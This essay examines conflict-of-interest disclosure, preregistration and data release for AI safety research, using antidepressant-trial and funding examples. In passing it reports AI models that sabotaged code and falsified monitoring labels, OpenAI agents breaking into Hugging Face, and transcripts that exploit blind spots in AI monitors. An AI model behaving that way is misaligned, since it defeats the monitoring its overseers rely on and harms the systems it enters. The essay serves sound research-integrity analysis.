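# Conflict-of-interest disclosure, preregistration and data release in AI safety publishing

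## What medicine requires and how AI safety findings are published

Conflict-of-interest disclosure, preregistration and data release help readers judge how far a finding depends on the people who produced it. Authors disclose their interests by stating who pays them and what else they stand to gain or lose. They preregister a study by publishing its plan before they know the results. They release data by giving other people the material behind their conclusions, so that others can check the work. Medicine has turned much of this into rules, especially for clinical trials, which test treatments on patients.

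AI safety researchers study whether artificial intelligence systems can do serious harm, whether they tend to, and whether the safeguards on them hold. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do. The companies that build the systems run many of these tests and publish the results themselves. Other results come from outside organisations that need a company's cooperation to access its models, or from groups that campaign for or against regulation. None of this makes the findings wrong, but their reader is in much the same position as a doctor reading a drug company's report on its own drug, and medicine has a long record of what can go wrong with such reports.

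### Interest, bias and misconduct

A researcher has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, such as pay, shares or a cause, could influence their judgment, whether or not it does. The standard analysis is the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 study of American medicine. In this analysis, a researcher's primary interest is valid research, and secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most secondary interests are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

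Conflict-of-interest policies concentrate on money. The National Academies' reason is practical, that money is easier to establish and count than ambition, and it doesn't depend on money being more corrupting. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors whose recommendations many journals follow, takes a broader view. Its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* also mentions personal rivalries, academic competition and intellectual beliefs. Intellectual beliefs matter a good deal in AI safety, where a researcher may own no shares in anything but have spent years arguing for a particular law.

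Bias is a distortion in the work, while a conflict of interest is a situation that creates a risk of bias. Identifying a conflict is therefore not a judgment of the researcher, who may have a large shareholding and still report impeccably. Researchers with no stake can also produce badly skewed studies. People accused of a conflict often say that others should judge their results and ignore their finances. The National Academies reject this defense because most readers are in no position to judge the results, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Examining motives works no better, since outsiders can rarely establish them and a secondary interest can sway people without their noticing.

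Misconduct is narrower still, because it consists of acts. The US rules for federally funded health research define it as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error and differences of opinion, as the Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) explains. That definition doesn't cover having an interest or hiding one, though the ICMJE editors treat deliberately failing to report a relationship that their form asks about as misconduct.

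### Plans and data

Preregistration means recording hypotheses, methods and analysis with a time stamp before the results are known. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists three features: researchers specify the design and analysis in advance, post the plan publicly before seeing any outcomes, and then report every analysis they planned. People tend to forget the third, but a plan constrains researchers very little if nobody compares it with the finished paper.

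The case for preregistration rests on what methodologists call researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices about design and analysis that can change a result. Suppose a statistical test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests of that kind has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of at least one false alarm. The chance is usually lower in practice because real analyses of one data set overlap, but running more tests still raises it. If the paper describes only the analysis that worked, a reader cannot know about the other nineteen. This can happen without fraud, since the researcher may sincerely believe that the successful analysis was the sensible one all along.

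Preregistration allows exploratory analysis but separates it from confirmatory analysis. Confirmatory analysis tests a prediction fixed in advance, while exploratory analysis looks for patterns that suggest predictions to test later. *Preregistration in diverse contexts* supports preregistration but cites Szollosi and Donkin as critics of this distinction. Even so, readers can judge results better when they know which analyses were planned in advance.

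Even a faithful report of a planned analysis can contain mistakes, and other researchers can find them only if the underlying records are shared. In a clinical trial, these records are each participant's results, with identifying details removed, and the documents needed to interpret them.

### The antidepressant trials

The best-known measurement of what happens without these practices concerns antidepressants. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to rely on, and must specify the exact methods beforehand. It later submits its raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves. The FDA therefore had a list of antidepressant trials, each with its main outcome fixed in advance, while doctors had only what the journals published.

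In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared FDA reviews of antidepressant trials with published articles. They took 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, from the reviews and searched for an article on each trial. When they found none, they wrote to the manufacturer.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Not published |
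|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) reported success, but the FDA judged that only 51% of the trials in its full set had succeeded. Turner and colleagues also measured the strength of the drugs' effect as the difference between the average results on drug and on placebo, divided by the spread of results among patients. On this scale, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The effect was 0.41 in the published trials and 0.31 in the full FDA set, so publication had inflated the apparent effect by about a third.

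The eleven trials in the fourth column are perhaps the most instructive. In each, the drug failed on the plan's primary outcome, and the article put a positive result in its place. Nine of the articles omitted the failed outcome entirely. A reader could not have caught this from the article alone, because the evidence was in a plan held by the regulator.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. They could not tell whether companies had withheld papers or journals had rejected them. They excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted some trials as unpublished that had appeared in such articles. They examined whether the drugs worked, but not their side effects. Each drug still beat placebo when they pooled its trials, so their finding is that the drugs' benefits were exaggerated, not that the drugs are useless. Turner also disclosed that he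 had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, which might lead a suspicious reader to question the use of the FDA's verdict as the yardstick. The article's justification for that choice is sound: the companies had committed to the FDA's methods before seeing the results, whether or not those methods were the best.

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) later covered 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, compared with 11% in the older group by the update's count, and the inflation of the effect had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. This is real progress, though with four drugs it is hard to say what caused it. The old pattern persisted for one of the four, vilazodone, whose two positive trials were published in journals while its five negative ones were not. The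 two positive trials have public registry numbers, but the paper lists none for the other five.

### The clinical rules

Most of the rules were in place by the time Turner's first comparison appeared, but the drugs in it predated them. In 1997, Congress ordered a public register of certain drug trials. ClinicalTrials.gov opened on February 29, 2000, with just over 4,000 studies, most of them sponsored by the government's National Institutes of Health, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Debut of ClinicalTrials.gov* (2000). Registration remained largely voluntary in practice.

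ICMJE's 2004 statement, *Clinical Trial Registration*, announced that eleven journals would not consider a trial that began enrolling patients after July 1, 2005 unless its researchers had registered it by the time enrolment began. Trials that began enrolling earlier had to be registered by September 13, 2005. An entry had to give, among other things, the hypothesis, the primary and secondary outcomes, the target number of patients and the source of funding. The register had to be free for anyone to search. The editors expected companies to object that registration would cause delay and reveal their plans to competitors, and replied that greater public confidence would compensate for these drawbacks. They also appealed to an obligation to the patients who volunteer. AI evaluations usually have no such volunteers, so the argument for registering them has to rest on what readers and the public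 need to know.

ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, the current version of the rules, states that registering a trial retrospectively, for instance when submitting the paper, serves none of the purposes of registration. The first purpose it lists is to prevent selective publication and selective reporting.

In 2007 Congress passed a broader law, which covered more kinds of trial, required sponsors to post summary results, including harmful events, and set fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *History, Policies, and Laws*, the register's own chronology. Sponsors have not always complied. The results database opened in September 2008. The ICMJE editors later added rules on data sharing. Trial reports submitted to their journals since July 1, 2018 have needed a data-sharing statement, and trials that began enrolling from January 1, 2019 have needed a sharing plan in their registration. Authors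 must state whether they will share participants' data, which data, when and with whom. They may decline to share, but they may not answer "undecided". The editors are still revising their recommendations, and The Publication Plan's *ICMJE Recommendations 2026 update* (2026) lists changes to the passages on authors' access to trial data, funding sources and the timing of registration.

### Where AI safety findings appear

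The editors had power because researchers wanted to publish in their journals and the editors could refuse. Much of the important work on AI safety never goes through anyone with that power.

The most closely read documents are system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models to describe tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, sets out the company's own pre-release evaluations. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes the report. Outsiders can criticise a card once it is published, as the Norwegian research institute Simula did in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Its reviewers compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to see how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, but they did not test the models.

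Such documents can include bad news. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. But readers see only what the developer decided to include and have no list of every test it ran.

Developers also publish research on their own sites. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a piece in July 2026 about models from several developers that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified monitoring labels. The work may be excellent, but it is a company's account of how its competitors' products misbehave. Anyone, including a company, can also post a preprint, which is a manuscript put online without waiting for peer review. Preprint servers screen submissions lightly and do not guarantee that the results are correct.

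Third-party evaluators, organisations that test a developer's model without being part of the developer, publish their own reports, though readers may also get their findings second-hand. The Fable 5.1 card mentions testing by METR, an independent evaluator, and its summary gives the result in one sentence, as consistent with Anthropic's own assessment. How freely evaluators can publish depends on what the developer allows. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* assessed the safety policies of 12 companies, and all 12 scored zero on whether they commit to letting outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. These scores measure only the companies' commitments and are not evidence that any company suppressed a report.

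The remaining outlets are conferences, the main venue for formal publication in machine learning, and journals, which publish fewer papers. Reviewers read the work and programme chairs or editors can reject it, so these are the only outlets on the list where somebody outside the author's circle could demand a registration number or an interest statement before publication. Even there, preregistration is not yet routine. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, a paper at one of the field's largest conferences, Vaccaro (2026) was still urging conferences, journals and funders to make it standard.

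### How an evaluation differs from a drug trial

Drug trials are slow and expensive, which limits how many versions anyone can try. Rerunning an AI experiment takes, in Vaccaro's phrase, "seconds and pennies", and researchers have just as much freedom to choose the model, the prompt wording, the settings and how to handle refusals. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the human habit of letting an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment, the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. An author could have selected publishable results showing human-like anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

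Because language model evaluations are cheap to run, a preregistration's time stamp is also weaker evidence that the plan came before the results. A company would struggle to run a clinical trial in secret and register it afterwards as a plan, because enrolling patients takes months and leaves records with hospitals and ethics committees. A researcher could do the same with a language model in an afternoon. However, a sceptic can repeat an evaluation far more cheaply than a trial, provided the model is still available.

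By the time others try to replicate a study, the AI model it tested has often been changed or replaced. Fluoxetine, by contrast, is the same molecule today as when the FDA approved it in 1987, and researchers could use it as a comparison drug in trials of vilazodone, approved in 2011. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates from February, and by July 24 the company was presenting Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8. Journal review can easily take longer than that. Vaccaro adds that providers may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, so a failed replication may mean that the original finding was wrong or only that the model was different.

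A drug company controls its product before approval, but it must give its raw data to a regulator that does its own analysis, and independent researchers can obtain the drug after approval. An AI developer can keep the more revealing version of a model to itself and a few partners. In June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anyone else who tests Fable 5 for dangerous abilities learns how well the safeguards hold, but not much about what the underlying model could do without them.

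Releasing AI safety data creates problems that medicine hardly has. The main danger in releasing medical trial records is to patients' privacy, and removing identifying details greatly reduces it. The transcript of an AI evaluation, meaning the full record of a test run, may contain a working method for breaking into a computer system, which is just as dangerous without the names. In May 2026 Anthropic's blog described SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of transcripts that exploit blind spots in the systems people use to monitor AI. Such a collection is useful both for repairing monitors and for evading them. Even harmless test questions can lose their value on release, because developers may train later models on them, knowingly or not, and those models will score better than they should.

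## Identifying the interests behind a finding

Researchers who want to disclose an interest, and readers who want to allow for one, can look for it by asking who would be better off if the finding had come out differently. This is more useful than asking whether the authors are independent, because almost everyone who can test an advanced AI model depends on somebody. These interests can change from one finding to the next even when the authors are the same. A developer testing whether its safeguards stop people from making a biological weapon gains from a reassuring result. When the same developer tests how well its model breaks into computer systems, it may gain from an alarming result, because that advertises the model's ability and could support rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

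### Drawing up the list

The list of interests starts with each author, then extends to the author's employer, the employer's funders and the funders' own investments. Medical forms are a good model for the early steps. *Declaration of competing interests*, a guide from the European Association of Science Editors based on the ICMJE form, covers all support for the study itself, as well as grants, contracts, royalties and consulting over the past 36 months. An early version of the ICMJE form also covered the finances of spouses and of children under 18, according to The Scientist's *Med journals adopt disclosure rules*.

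*Managing Conflicts of Interest* describes a distinction used by Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines. A payment from the maker of the product under review is a "specific" interest, and a payment from elsewhere in the industry is "non-specific". By that rule, a consultant to OpenAI has a specific interest in a study of OpenAI's models and a non-specific one in a study of Anthropic's. *Reporting animal research*, a guideline for laboratory studies, also counts goods in kind and unpaid advisory posts as interests. Free use of a model is a good in kind. METR, for example, has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" (tokens are the units in which companies meter the use of their models).

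Each entry should record which way the interest could bias the result. The table lists the main possibilities, which are reasons to look more closely and not observed effects.

| Interest | Possible push towards reassurance | Possible push towards alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Job or shares at a developer | Bad news can delay a release or lower the share price | A dangerous ability is also an impressive one, and a competitor's failure is welcome |
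| Grant | The funder opposes regulation or has money in AI | A funder of work on a risk may lose interest if the risk looks small |
| Consultancy | The client may not rehire a critic | A client that sells safeguards gains from fear |
| Free access or computing credits | Criticism may seem ungrateful, and paying would be expensive | A striking result helps to justify the credits |
| Need for future access | A harsh report may end the access | Weak, unless the developer wants a warning published |
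| Funder's investments | Bad news about the company shrinks the funder's budget | Bad news about its competitor may enlarge the budget |
| Hope of a job | The author avoids offending a likely employer | A spectacular demonstration attracts recruiters |
| Policy cause | Opponents of regulation gain from findings of safety | Supporters of regulation gain from findings of danger |

Disclosures need to list future access separately from free credits, because an evaluator could raise money to pay for tokens but cannot buy access to an unreleased model that the developer won't share. Hopes of a job are the hardest interest to declare because nothing has happened yet, but they are plausible. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) cites earlier work that found 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moving to industry.

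Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, is an example of an organisation with many interests to disclose. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million since June 2022 from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The page also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and discloses that Epoch AI keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks within a diversified portfolio. If Epoch AI reported that AI progress was speeding up, its stocks might rise, its clients would probably be pleased, and a funder worried about AI would find its worries confirmed. All three interests would favour the same finding, although they come from people who disagree about much else.

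None of this suggests that Epoch AI's figures are wrong, and the organization states that it neither lobbies nor recommends policies. Everything in the example comes from its own disclosures. A group that disclosed nothing would appear to have fewer conflicts of interest, so anyone comparing two groups should first check that both have disclosed their interests in the same detail.

### Sponsorship and results in medicine

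The largest body of evidence linking interests to results comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other sponsors. It was published by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 1.17 to 1.37. If 40 of every 100 other studies were favourable, about 51 of every 100 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The review could pool only four papers on harms, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether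 sponsored studies differed from the others.

Differences in trial quality, as measured by the usual checklists, did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did no worse on random allocation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and they did better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment). Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias the standard tools do not detect.

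That conclusion is plausible, but the ratios alone don't establish it. Companies may mostly sponsor trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. A company can also get favorable results from accurate trials by avoiding comparisons with its competitors' drugs. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug.

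Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, came closer to isolating bias. They combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. Because a meta-analysis pools trials of much the same question, they avoided comparing a company's most promising drug with someone else's drug that was unlikely to work. They divided the treatment effect in commercially funded trials by the effect in the others, and a ratio below 1 means that the commercial trials exaggerated the benefit. The ratio for commercial funding as such was 1.06 (interval 0.95 to 1.17), so they found no exaggeration. For trials with a high risk that the funder had influenced the work, it was 0.88, an average exaggeration of 12%.

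Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, which makes the result more credible than if they had noticed it afterwards, but they still ask for confirmation because it differs from earlier findings. Lundh co-wrote both reviews. If the result holds, a list of interests should record how the funder could influence the study as well as how much it paid. For an AI evaluation, that means recording who chose the tests and who could change the report.

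### Industry ties in AI research

AI researchers have counted industry ties more often than they have tested their effects. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) classified author affiliations on 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, by matching company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one company-affiliated author, and that this share peaked at 36% in 2022. Only 2.68% had company authors alone, so most papers with a company author were collaborations.

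Bosten and Kleinberg define every company affiliation as a conflict of interest. They did not examine whether the findings favoured the companies, and they do not claim that the conflicts are a problem in themselves. Their count includes a company employee writing about Finnish grammar but misses a professor who holds company shares or a company grant. On a topic closer to AI safety, Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier study in which 59% of leading-journal papers on the ethical and social implications of AI had an author with financial ties to large technology companies.

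Gnewuch and Ruas looked at funding instead of affiliation, using the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. This method undercounts industry support because authors sometimes leave it out. The share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for papers with none.

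The correlation between funding type and citations was weak, at 0.133. Gnewuch and Ruas take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation in citations, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is under 2%. Citations also measure attention rather than bias. Meta's paper introducing PyTorch, a popular programming library, is often cited because people use the library. The study therefore supports the claim that company-funded work gets more attention in the field, but it provides little evidence about whether that work is biased.

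In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and six American universities, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks in everyday use, such as medical settings, misinformation and persuasion. After dividing credit for shared papers, they found that these topics made up 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial incentives steer companies away from research that could embarrass them or help people sue them.

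That may be right, but a gap of two percentage points is weak evidence for it, especially since the universities hardly covered these topics either. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, the companies had 24 papers and the universities had 28, even though the companies published less than half as many papers overall. The study left out system cards, where companies do discuss some of these risks. Its authors also have a cause to promote, as they work for or with the AI Disclosures Project and recommend that companies disclose more data.

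The choice of topics can mislead readers even when every paper is sound. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes food-industry research in which 40% of sponsored projects concerned lack of exercise and 10% concerned highly processed food. Anyone who relied on that research would probably blame obesity on inactivity.

None of these three AI studies compared company researchers' conclusions about a model with outsiders' conclusions about the same one, which would be the most direct test for bias. That comparison would require several teams with different interests to run the same evaluation on the same model with the same settings.

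### Beliefs and causes

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled against a smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. The judge considered the company's well-paid experts less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the subject. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) opens with this case as a warning. Bero and Grundy (Bero also worked on the Cochrane review) worry mainly that discussing beliefs and commitments will draw attention away from financial interests, where the evidence of harm is much stronger.

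Bero and Grundy offer three rules of thumb for recognising a conflict of interest. First, it can in theory be removed. A researcher can sell shares, for example, but can't undo their training. Second, it biases people in a consistent direction in given circumstances. Third, it can influence many people, as when a sponsor funds much of a field. They class personal beliefs, schools of thought and advocacy positions as interests that everyone has in some form, and they worry about institutions excluding people for them. They cite an analysis of FDA advisory committees in which every removal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry, while no expert had been removed for supporting a product.

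The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has a policy that extends beyond money, and it considers perceived conflicts as important as actual ones. Its early disclosure form covered political, personal, institutional and religious ties that "a reasonable reader would want to know about". NICE's rules specifically include holding office in an advocacy group with a direct interest in the matter. In *Understanding "interests"*, Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) reply to Bero and Grundy that non-financial conflicts need managing too. They argue that status and reputation can drive people at least as strongly as money and are often entangled with it. They concede that researchers have studied the effects of non-financial conflicts much less.

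Suppose that two groups publish evaluations of the same model. One is funded by donations and campaigns for a licensing law, and the other is funded by AI companies and campaigns against it. Under the editors' approach, both groups declare their funding and their cause. Under Bero and Grundy's approach, the industry-backed group has an obvious conflict of interest, while the other group's advocacy is only an interest.

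But under Bero and Grundy's own rules, the interest of the group that wants licensing looks rather like a conflict of interest. The group could drop the policy or separate its research from its campaign, whereas a person cannot drop an upbringing. The direction of its bias is predictable, since evidence of danger helps the campaign. A rich donor can also support a dozen such groups and spread one view across a field, much as a corporate sponsor can. Bero and Grundy's argument works well for a scientist who has come to favour regulation through her research, or for an engineer who opposes it on principle and takes no industry money, but much less well for an organisation whose income depends on a belief.

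Both camps would have researchers disclose the causes they support. Bero and Grundy want researchers to examine their own positions openly, and their suggested questions include "What are their advocacy positions?" The camps disagree only about what should follow from disclosure, and the FDA example is a good reason for caution. A conference that barred reviewers who had publicly supported AI regulation but kept those with industry salaries would make its panel less balanced. Declaring an advocacy interest should be routine, but excluding someone for it should require a further reason.

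### Funders with a stake in AI companies

The outermost entry on the list, what the funders own, has led to a serious accusation that the philanthropists who pay for scrutiny of AI companies have ties to those companies. Such ties have certainly existed. Fortune (2025) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic, and that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also backed efforts to reduce the dangers of AI. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying its customers.

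*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter essay, makes the accusation about the present and focuses on Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion, most of it from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Some of the essay's links hold up much better than others when checked.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Redwood was one of two outside organisations that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* gives the exact sum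 from the grant records, $36,566,000. The essay puts all of the funder's past grants to Redwood at about $25 million, which is less than this one grant. It also describes $336 million first as the funder's spending on AI safety since 2017 and later as its spending on all causes since 2011. The later description cannot be right if the total for all causes is $7 billion.

The personal link also exists, but it is to Anthropic, not OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* confirms this and discloses in the same sentence that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder. In the Redwood case, the worry would therefore be harshness towards the company under investigation, as a competitor of Anthropic, rather than leniency.

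The essay reports no evidence that Karnofsky has influenced grants since joining Anthropic, but asserts that no mechanism exists to prevent him from doing so. This overstates the case, because Coefficient Giving does have a mechanism, which requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose close relationships that could create a conflict. An earlier version of the policy, from Open Philanthropy, named family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests, and required an update at least once a year. Internal disclosure doesn't guarantee that conflicts won't influence grants, and it gives outsiders little to check.

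For METR, the essay errs in the other direction by presenting it as having deliberately moved away from the dominant funding network. On its own page, METR thanks Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and donors acting on recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which the essay elsewhere includes in that network. According to the essay, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is backed by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led an investment round in Anthropic in 2021. METR's list does not name Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others", so the omission doesn't rule out funding from it. METR does refuse donations from employees of leading AI companies. Epoch AI's page is easier to read because it gives dates and amounts. Besides the grants from Coefficient Giving, it lists $600,000 from Tallinn in January 2025 and two later grants from the Survival and Flourishing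 Fund.

The essay also names Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, and reports that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its ratings. It adds that SaferAI has marked Anthropic down three times. These claims, like the one about Tallinn's investment, rest on the essay alone, so a careful author would confirm them with the people concerned before repeating them as fact.

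The link that would matter most has the weakest evidence. According to the *Dustin Moskovitz* page on Longterm Wiki, an online reference compiled from other sources, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. A statement from the couple or their foundation would be much better evidence. If the page is correct, the couple no longer stand to profit personally from that stake, but how much they can give away could still depend on Anthropic's value.

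Larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Fortune (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion in June. Smith reports that Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic executives and likely to be one of the two main channels for the new AI fortunes. TNW infers that budgets for examining AI companies will depend on those companies' valuations and would shrink in a crash. This is still a forecast. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and the co-founders' pledge names no recipients. But the hope of a gift can influence a funder before any money arrives, just as the hope of a job can influence a researcher, so hoped-for gifts belong on the list too.

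## Writing the funding and interest statement

Once authors have listed their interests, they need to disclose them to readers. The ICMJE disclosure form is a good model because authors report one kind of tie at a time, which makes a blanket "no conflicts" harder to write. They also report whether each payment went to them or to their institution. A paper on AI safety needs these disclosures, plus an account of how the authors got access to the model.

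### Line by line

The opening line should name who paid for the study, how much, when and for what. Authors who leave out small sums should give the threshold. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, for instance, lists only donations of $70,000 or more. It includes a $70,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in March 2025 for improving FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Readers of a FrontierMath score can tell from that entry that Coefficient Giving funded work on the test itself, not just the organisation behind it.

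The statement next lists support in kind and its monetary value, because "free access to the model" could mean $50 of use or $500,000. Authors can usually calculate this value from the developer's list price. Company engineers' time and help with writing also count as support in kind.

Readers also need to know each author's employer, recent jobs, consulting work and shareholdings. MIT (2017) counts stock, stock options and warrants as equity in its policy on research conflicts. This matters in AI because developers often pay staff partly in equity. Authors need not publish exact holdings, but they should give a range, because $2 million of shares is a much greater temptation than $2,000.

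AI papers must above all add a line on access. Authors should state which version of the model they tested, when, whether its safeguards were on, and what they asked to see but couldn't. They should also state what they agreed to in return, such as confidentiality or letting the developer read a draft, and whether the developer has seen the test questions. Medical forms don't include that last item because a drug, unlike a model, can't be trained on the test.

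The statement needs to describe the funder's role separately for design, testing, analysis, writing and the decision to publish. If Nejstgaard and colleagues' result for medical trials also holds for AI, readers may learn more from these details than from the amount of funding.

Authors should give the dates that the statement covers, because journals ask about different periods. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Nature* looks back three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five. A researcher who left an AI developer four and a half years ago would have to declare the job to *Science* but not to the other two. Authors should also declare any shares they still hold, however long ago they got them.

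Authors with nothing to declare should be just as specific. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest replacing the stock statement of no competing interests with one that rules out "funding, collaboration, or employment" with any company in the industry. If such a specific statement is false, it is much harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

### A vague statement and a full one

Suppose that three researchers at a nonprofit test whether an AI model will help someone break into a computer network. All the names here are invented. A vague statement might read:

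> Partners in industry and philanthropy supported this research. One author previously worked in the AI industry. The funders had no undue influence on the work. The authors declare no competing interests.

A full statement for the same study might read:

> The Ossel Foundation gave the Tarnwick Institute $180,000 for this study in January 2026. Ossel owns shares in Corvane, which developed the tested model. Corvane gave the authors free use of the model, worth about $42,000 at list price. Tarnwick employs all three authors. R. Okafor worked for Corvane until June 2024 and holds options on its shares worth between $10,000 and $50,000. Okafor helped to build the test environment but did not choose the tasks, score the results or write the conclusions. A. Lind's husband works in Corvane's sales department. From 4 to 22 May 2026, Corvane let the authors test an unreleased version of its model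 with the safeguards off, but refused their request for the model's written reasoning. Tarnwick hopes to test Corvane's next model and needs Corvane's permission. The authors designed the study, analysed the results and decided to publish. Corvane suggested 12 of the 60 tasks, which the paper reports separately. It has seen those 12 but not the other 48. Corvane read a draft for confidential information and asked for two cuts. The authors made one, which removed a server address. Ossel did not see the results before publication. Tarnwick campaigns for a law that would require outside testing of AI models, and M. Sato spoke for it at a public hearing in February 2026. This statement covers all support for the study and the authors' other ties from 1 June 2023 to 1 June 2026. In that period the authors had no other funding, employment, consulting, paid travel or shares from any AI developer.

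The vague version doesn't disclose that the "partner in industry" made the tested model, or that one author would lose money if the model did badly, though almost every sentence in it is defensible. The word "undue" also leaves the authors to decide how much influence is too much.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues give this level of detail in their own statement. They disclose conference accommodation paid for by Google and Meta, a paid talk at Amazon, and funding and computing credits that Microsoft gave to a centre where two of them are affiliated. They also list a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018, although the author concerned received no money from it and none of the three journals requires disclosure of grants that old. They don't give the size of Microsoft's support, which would have been more useful than the Meta grant.

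### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished and very hard math problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20 with a score of 25.2% on the benchmark, against a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper added the sentence "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The four earlier versions had not mentioned OpenAI. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew attention to the change and complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying.

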